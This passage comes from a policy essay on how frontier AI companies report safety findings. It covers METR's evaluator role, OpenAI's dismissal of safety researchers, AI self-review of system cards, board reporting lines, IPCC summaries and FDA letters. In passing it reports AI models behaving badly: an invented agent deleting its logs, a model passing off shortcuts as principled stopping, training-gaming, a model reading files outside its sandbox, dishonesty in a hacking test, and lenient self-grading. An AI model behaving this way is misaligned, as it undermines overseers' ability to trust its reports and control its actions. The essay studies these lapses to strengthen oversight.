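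The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges calls this the least important of the four, but it may deserve more weight because it affects how hard METR can push on everything else. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its government supervisor for writing a harsh report. METR can publish, but it can't stop a release or demand a document.

METR has not claimed such powers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. So the comparison with bank supervisors was Anthropic's, and Gyges is right that it makes a voluntary arrangement sound stronger than it is. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate and, according to EconoTimes, plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including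 their funding and independence.

Later events provide some support for each side. In November, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's statement that its models were below the early warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of losing access might have avoided doing that. But METR could not overrule Anthropic's redactions.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

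Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni thinks OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

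OpenAI denied this. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

These accounts conflict about motive, but some of their factual claims could be true together. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still send it something the rules forbid. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. To tell what happened, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, which policy it broke, and whether OpenAI had punished other employees for similar breaches. OpenAI has published none of this, and has a plausible reason not to if the material was sensitive.

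The researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI had its facts right. An engineer who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably tell an evaluator less than they permit. California's SB 53 might not protect that engineer, because it covers reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators.

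OpenAI continued to work publicly with METR's findings after the dismissals. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. The work may have started before the dismissals, so it doesn't show how freely OpenAI's staff have talked to evaluators since.

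### Government testers

A government institute doesn't need an AI company's money or goodwill to survive. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Four weeks after the launch, they published a detailed technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covering biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. The report included the instructions for one of their automatic graders. Company system cards from the following spring did not fully describe their prompts and tools.

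But the institutes also relied on companies to hand over their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing. Three months later a British minister told Parliament that the institute had a strong relationship with Anthropic and was still testing the most capable models before their release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The answer may be accurate, since the institute can test most leading models while missing one, but it doesn't name the models or mention that a company had recently declined to submit one.

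The European Commission can now insist on seeing documents and testing models, but it does not have to publish everything it finds. A regulator can therefore have much better access than METR and still tell the public less.

### What an auditor would add

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would use secure access to private information to verify companies' safety and security claims and to compare the companies' practices with agreed standards. The four proposed levels of assurance range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. The paper suggests the lowest level as a starting point for the industry and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most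 advanced companies.

Readers have to study the details of each METR review to learn how thorough it was, because "Reviewed by METR" can mean either a light reading of one document or eleven weeks of work inside the company. The levels would make the difference obvious by giving each review a standard label, as long as auditors could also report what a company had refused to show them.

Brundage and his colleagues argue that publishing more would not be enough, because some details have to stay secret and need experts to interpret them. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on private audits alone. Companies don't yet make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger, so an auditor who approved a company's argument in private would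 be relying on personal judgement. Other experts couldn't learn from the evidence or dispute it.

Financial auditors can work in private partly because accountants have agreed on public rules for what counts as revenue. An AI auditor could confirm that the invented agent deleted its log in 12 of 200 trials and that the company described the test honestly, but nobody has yet agreed on how many deletions would be too many.

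## Which reporting arrangements keep findings intact?

In each of the five arrangements below, someone other than the usual editors writes or must approve a text. Outside evaluators can do this, but they see only what a company agrees to show them. A company can also change its own reporting, for example by publishing its employees' disagreements. Climate science and drug regulation offer two more models.

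| Arrangement | Who writes | Who may change the text | Who can see a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published internal dissent | A separate team of employees | The team, but its employer decides whether to publish | Readers can compare the report with the dissent, but not with earlier drafts |
| AI check | The company's own model | The company, which sets the instructions and decides whether to print the answer | Readers see the main instructions and one answer |
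| Direct line to the board | Safety staff, or executives on their behalf | Managers, unless staff can send directors their own text | Directors, if they also get the original |
| Negotiated summary | Scientists | Governments, if the scientists confirm that the new wording fits the full report | Anyone who compares the summary with the full report |
| Regulator's own words | The regulator | The regulator, which removes trade secrets | Anyone who compares the company's announcement with the regulator's letter |

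### A published internal dissent

When Anthropic released its pilot report on sabotage in October 2025, it also released a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four people who wrote the report and two others, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who wrote the critique. Bowman said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that the reviewers had the same information as his team, checked its facts and did their own analysis of many of the results.

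The reviewers accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. The authors rejected some of their concerns. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they published anyway. This probably served readers better than waiting, because colleagues who settle a disagreement in private often leave no sign that it existed.

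The team could also read everything that Anthropic had redacted. According to Anthropic (2025), the company's wider technical staff could read it too. Anthropic repeated this arrangement for its 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. If an editor removed an embarrassing result and called it a trade secret, many colleagues might notice. They couldn't tell the public what the passage contained, but they could object inside the company.

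Bowman and colleagues write that the drafting and the reviews led them to revise their account of how a model might cause harm. They also supported changes to training meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. METR also reviewed the report, so it isn't possible to tell how much the internal team contributed to these changes. Nobody has compared reports that had a published dissent with similar reports that didn't.

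The pilot was also an easy test of the arrangement, because no release depended on it. Opus 4 hadn't reached the threshold at which Anthropic's policy required such a report. A harder test would come if the team concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the company wanted to release it that week. Ziegler and Hubinger's employer could then refuse to publish their review or ask them to soften it.

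Having an outside reader see the drafts would make it harder to remove a serious objection unnoticed. METR received an unredacted draft of the internal review in 2025, and later a draft of the team's review of the Opus 4.6 report (METR, 2026). It could have noticed if a serious objection had disappeared before the final version, though its agreement with Anthropic might have limited what it could say.

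A company can do something similar on a smaller scale without a special team. The STREAM checklist already gives credit for reporting whether anyone disagreed with a verdict, and one sentence in a system card would be enough. For the invented agent, it might read, "Two of the five testers thought we should repeat the test on the release version before launch."

### Claude's review of Anthropic's documents

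Anthropic has also begun asking its own models whether its documents are fair. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each have a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", and the August 2026 risk report has a similar one.

For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment chapter. The reviewing model could also read many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and direct other AI agents to investigate particular points. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with those discussions and look for material misrepresentations or missing concerns. Anthropic also asked for a short opinion for publication that left out commercially sensitive information, details that could help people misuse the model, and claims the company couldn't substantiate.

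Mythos Preview called the draft broadly accurate and candid, and reported no false statements. It had three main criticisms:

- Anthropic had concluded that the model's habit of speculating about how graders would score it did not affect its outward behaviour. The draft could have acknowledged more clearly that no test looked specifically for training-gaming, in which a model behaves so as to score well in training instead of doing what its trainers intend.
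- Staff had discussed a pattern in which the model stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. Tools for examining the model's internal activity reportedly suggested that it was aware of taking a shortcut. The draft covered the two halves of this finding in separate sections and could have connected them.
- The authors should confirm that a claim about behaviour late in training had been checked on the version they were releasing.

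In its printed reply, Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that better measurements of training-gaming would be desirable, but didn't mention the other two points.

For the Fable 5.1 card in September, Anthropic gave the same job to Claude Mythos 5. The model called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary" and wrote that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data. It had reservations about what Anthropic had chosen to include. The card described an incident in which an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment for the test. Mythos 5 noted that staff had grouped this incident with two other observations, which the card covered only in aggregate. The draft also omitted one borderline result and some known gaps in the company's automated tests.

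Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe the two observations and considered both less concerning than the incident in the card. It had left out the borderline result because the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It considered the main gap unavoidable because some behaviours are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of tests.

The reply about the two observations shows that an outside organisation can also limit what a company publishes. Without the AI's review, readers might not have known that those observations existed as separate events. So the review added information to the card, even though Anthropic disagreed about its importance.

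A review by a company's own model is still weak evidence. Anthropic trained the model, wrote its instructions, chose what it could read and decided to publish its answer. The cards include the short opinion the model wrote for publication, but not any longer assessment it may have given the staff. These sections also don't give the number of times Anthropic ran the review, so readers couldn't tell if one answer had been much harsher than the others.

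The reviews aren't independent of each other either. When preparing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic found that Claude would come across information about its review of the previous Opus card and write a very similar review. Anthropic sensibly told the model to avoid earlier reviews and, to its credit, disclosed the problem. But the problem shows that a series of favourable reviews could contain little more evidence than the first one.

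The model's character matters too. Anthropic later called Mythos 5's conduct in the British hacking test severely dishonest. A model that behaves badly under pressure in a hacking task can still compare two texts accurately, but a company would be unlikely to choose a human auditor with that record. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Mythos 5.1 didn't write either of the reviews above, but the same leniency could affect the result if it reviews a later card that Claude helped to write.

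Even an honest reviewer could miss a doubt that nobody wrote down. If a tester mentioned a problem only in a meeting, or kept quiet about it, the model would find no record of it on Slack.

The best argument for the AI check is that it can read far more internal discussion than a busy colleague could, at little cost, before every release. Anthropic could measure how well it works by planting errors in drafts. Staff could give the model the full record of the invented agent's 12 deletions, with a draft that mentions only the 99.94% figure, and check whether it flags the omission. If they repeated this with a few hundred planted omissions and published the share the model caught, readers would know how far to trust a favourable review.

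### A direct line to the board

Directors can replace a chief executive, so they need findings that the chief executive hasn't filtered. Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker also called Mudge, as its security chief in November 2020 and fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a complaint to US regulators and the Justice Department, and the press published it in August.

Zatko alleged that a senior Twitter executive told him to present his first findings on the company's security to the board orally instead of sending a detailed written report. He also alleged that executives told him to present selected data that gave a false impression of progress, and that they had an outside consultant's report edited to hide the extent of the problems.

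One of Zatko's examples was a presentation to the board's risk committee, which showed that most employees' computers had security software installed. He said it left out that the software was reporting serious problems on about a third of those computers. If he was right, this was a case of reframing.

Twitter replied that it had fired Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance". It called his complaint "a false narrative" full of inaccuracies and lacking important context, and suggested he had timed it to cause harm. Elon Musk was then trying to abandon his agreement to buy the company. No court seems to have decided whether Twitter's executives misled its directors, so Zatko's account remains an allegation by someone with a reason to resent the company.

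Zatko was a senior executive who presented to the board, which is about as direct a line as most companies offer. That wouldn't help directors much if other executives could choose his slides or keep his report from them. This weakness would be real even if some of his allegations were wrong.

OpenAI's former directors have made a similar complaint. Helen Toner, who was on the board that briefly removed Sam Altman in November 2023, said in a 2024 interview that he had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who had since become the board's chair, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that the board did not remove Altman over concerns about product safety or security. His reply addressed the board's motive but didn't directly address whether directors had received accurate information.

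The leading AI companies describe different routes to the top:

| Company | Stated route for safety findings | Where someone could filter them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 framework) | An internal advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A board committee on safety and security can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them | The committee gets its reports from the leadership |
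| Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive it, with the internal comments | Directors usually see the comments only after the decision |
| Google DeepMind (2025 Frontier Safety Framework) | Internal safety and compliance councils review plans for dealing with models that reach a warning level | The framework doesn't set out a route to the board of Alphabet, its parent company |

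OpenAI and Google may have changed these arrangements since 2025. Anthropic's arrangement is the most useful for preserving a caveat, because directors can compare the report with colleagues' objections to it. OpenAI's board has explicit power to reverse a decision, but that helps only if directors learn that the decision may need reversing. The anonymous staff reports that SB 53 requires are another way to inform directors.

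Large US banks must have their chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. An AI company could copy this by letting its head of safety testing send directors a written report that no other executive may edit, and meet them regularly without the chief executive present. There is little evidence on how much this would improve decisions, because board papers are private and the public mostly hears about them when something has gone wrong. The public also wouldn't see the report, so a launch post could still distort a finding that reached directors intact.

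### Author control over a negotiated summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has to produce summaries that scientists can defend and about 195 governments can accept. Scientists write a long report and a draft summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet the authors for several days and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The authors have to confirm that any new wording is consistent with the full report.

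A government therefore can't add a claim that the authors say the report doesn't support, but it can block a sentence by refusing to accept it. The IPCC also publishes the full report, so anyone can look up what a sentence was based on.

In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) found that the summaries generally grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. Most company editors probably shorten safety findings, but these summaries grew partly because governments asked for more examples and more detail about the experts' judgement.

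The researchers followed one summary through every stage. The authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, in response to governments' written comments. These changes mainly made the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. At the meeting, delegates paid more attention to policy relevance, the range of examples and the finer points of expert judgement. The summaries scored about the same as professionally edited summaries of other assessments on several measures of reading ease.

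These results show that negotiation doesn't have to remove nuance. The study measured length, readability and the kinds of revision, so the results don't show whether the final summaries gave readers an accurate impression. Three of the study's four authors had helped to lead or run an IPCC working group, which gave them detailed knowledge of the process and a reason to think well of it.

Mach and colleagues also found that summaries shrank when a subject was politically sensitive and governments couldn't agree. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income and cut most of a section on international cooperation. The economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the underlying chapter, complained publicly that governments had rejected any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions. The evidence stayed in the full report, but few policymakers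 would have looked for it there. So even though authors can veto false statements, governments can still cut accurate findings from the summary.

Another weakness of the IPCC's rules is that after governments approve the summary, authors may edit the full report to match the approved wording. They have to list these changes, and most are probably harmless clarifications. At an AI company, the equivalent would be changing the system card to match the launch post, which would remove the best way to check the post.

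METR already has a small version of author control. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR published the same text on its website with a note explaining this process. Readers can't see what Anthropic changed, but they know that METR approved the result. METR also warned in the note that the observations dated from 23 September, before it finished its larger study of Anthropic's research speed.

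An AI company could give its own testers the same right over every public sentence about their tests. This would take little time, since a launch post usually contains only a few such sentences. The tester of the invented agent would presumably have refused to sign the sentence about 99.94% of actions, but she could not have made the company mention the deletions instead.

### The regulator's own words

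When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it can't approve a new drug in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing its reasons. For many years the agency generally kept these letters confidential while a drug remained unapproved, so investors, doctors and patients had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) worked at the FDA and could read both the agency's letters to companies and the companies' press releases. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors*, they split 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013 into 687 statements and looked for each one in the company's press release.

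| What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters for which the company issued no press release | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Letters whose press release matched none of the FDA's statements | 13 of 61 (21%) |
| All the FDA's statements that appeared in a press release | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug worked | 30 of 191 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new clinical trial where the company mentioned the request | 19 of 32 (59%) |
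| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients where the company mentioned this | 1 of 7 (14%) |

Companies kept hardly more of the FDA's statements about safety than of its other statements, so they were not cutting only minor details. Six of the seven companies whose FDA letters reported a higher death rate did not mention it in a press release. Companies were much more likely to mention a request for a new trial, perhaps because investors would soon notice the delay and cost. The overall rate of 14% still sounds worse than it is, because some of the FDA's statements concerned matters such as labelling or manufacturing that few readers would miss.

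The study is better evidence about omission than the studies of university press releases, because Lurie and colleagues started from the letters and so could count the 11 that led to no announcement. The researchers worked for the agency whose words companies had omitted, so their findings call for some caution, but judging whether a statement about deaths is missing takes fairly little interpretation.

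In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024 about products it later approved. Many of these letters were already available in its approval files. The more important change came in September, when it released 89 more letters, including some about products it hadn't approved, and promised to publish new ones promptly after sending them. It still removes trade secrets and other confidential information from the letters.

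A company can now expect readers to check its announcement against the letter soon afterwards, which should discourage the worst omissions, especially at companies whose shareholders might sue. But the 2015 study describes only the old arrangement, and someone would have to repeat it with recent letters to find out whether announcements have improved. Publication could also lead officials to write more cautiously, because they know that competitors and lawyers will read the letter, and the company might then learn less about what was wrong.

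### Which would suit AI companies?

The FDA study gives the strongest evidence, but mostly about the problem rather than the remedy. Publishing the regulator's letters needs less proof than the other remedies, because a published letter preserves the regulator's reasons whether or not the company repeats them. Publication is less certain to change what most people hear, since journalists may still rely on the company's press release.

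This arrangement is also the hardest of the five to copy. The FDA can write such a letter because it receives the trial data and decides whether a drug may be sold. No American agency does this for AI models before release. The European Commission comes closest, since it should already be receiving full reports on the most capable models. After reviewing each report, it could publish a short statement covering the main doubts and any information the company had refused to provide. Companies would probably object that this revealed secrets, but the FDA faces the same objection.

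Author control has the next best evidence, which comes from a careful study of how one organisation's summaries change and a well-documented case of what the process can't prevent. It would suit AI companies well because they could adopt it immediately, without a new law or an outside body. Its weakness is that companies can still leave findings out, though publishing dissents could partly make up for that. If a company left a test out of its launch post, the testers could have the right to add two sentences to the system card explaining why they thought the post should have included it. Anthropic's pilot shows that a company can publish its employees' criticism, at least when the critics agree with the main conclusion.

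Both rights would work only if testers were willing to use them. An employee may worry that refusing to approve a sentence the day before launch will hurt her chances of promotion. IPCC authors have less reason to worry because they usually have university jobs to return to. A company could reduce the pressure by requiring two signatures and recording every refusal for the board. Directors could then use their direct line to ask about the disputed sentences.

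The evidence for the AI check is weaker. It has received a few favourable reviews, but no one has published its error rate. It could still be useful before the testers sign, as a quick search for caveats dropped since the first internal memo. A false alarm would take them a few minutes to check, and they would remain responsible for the text. A company would be wrong to skip the human signatures because the model had approved the text.
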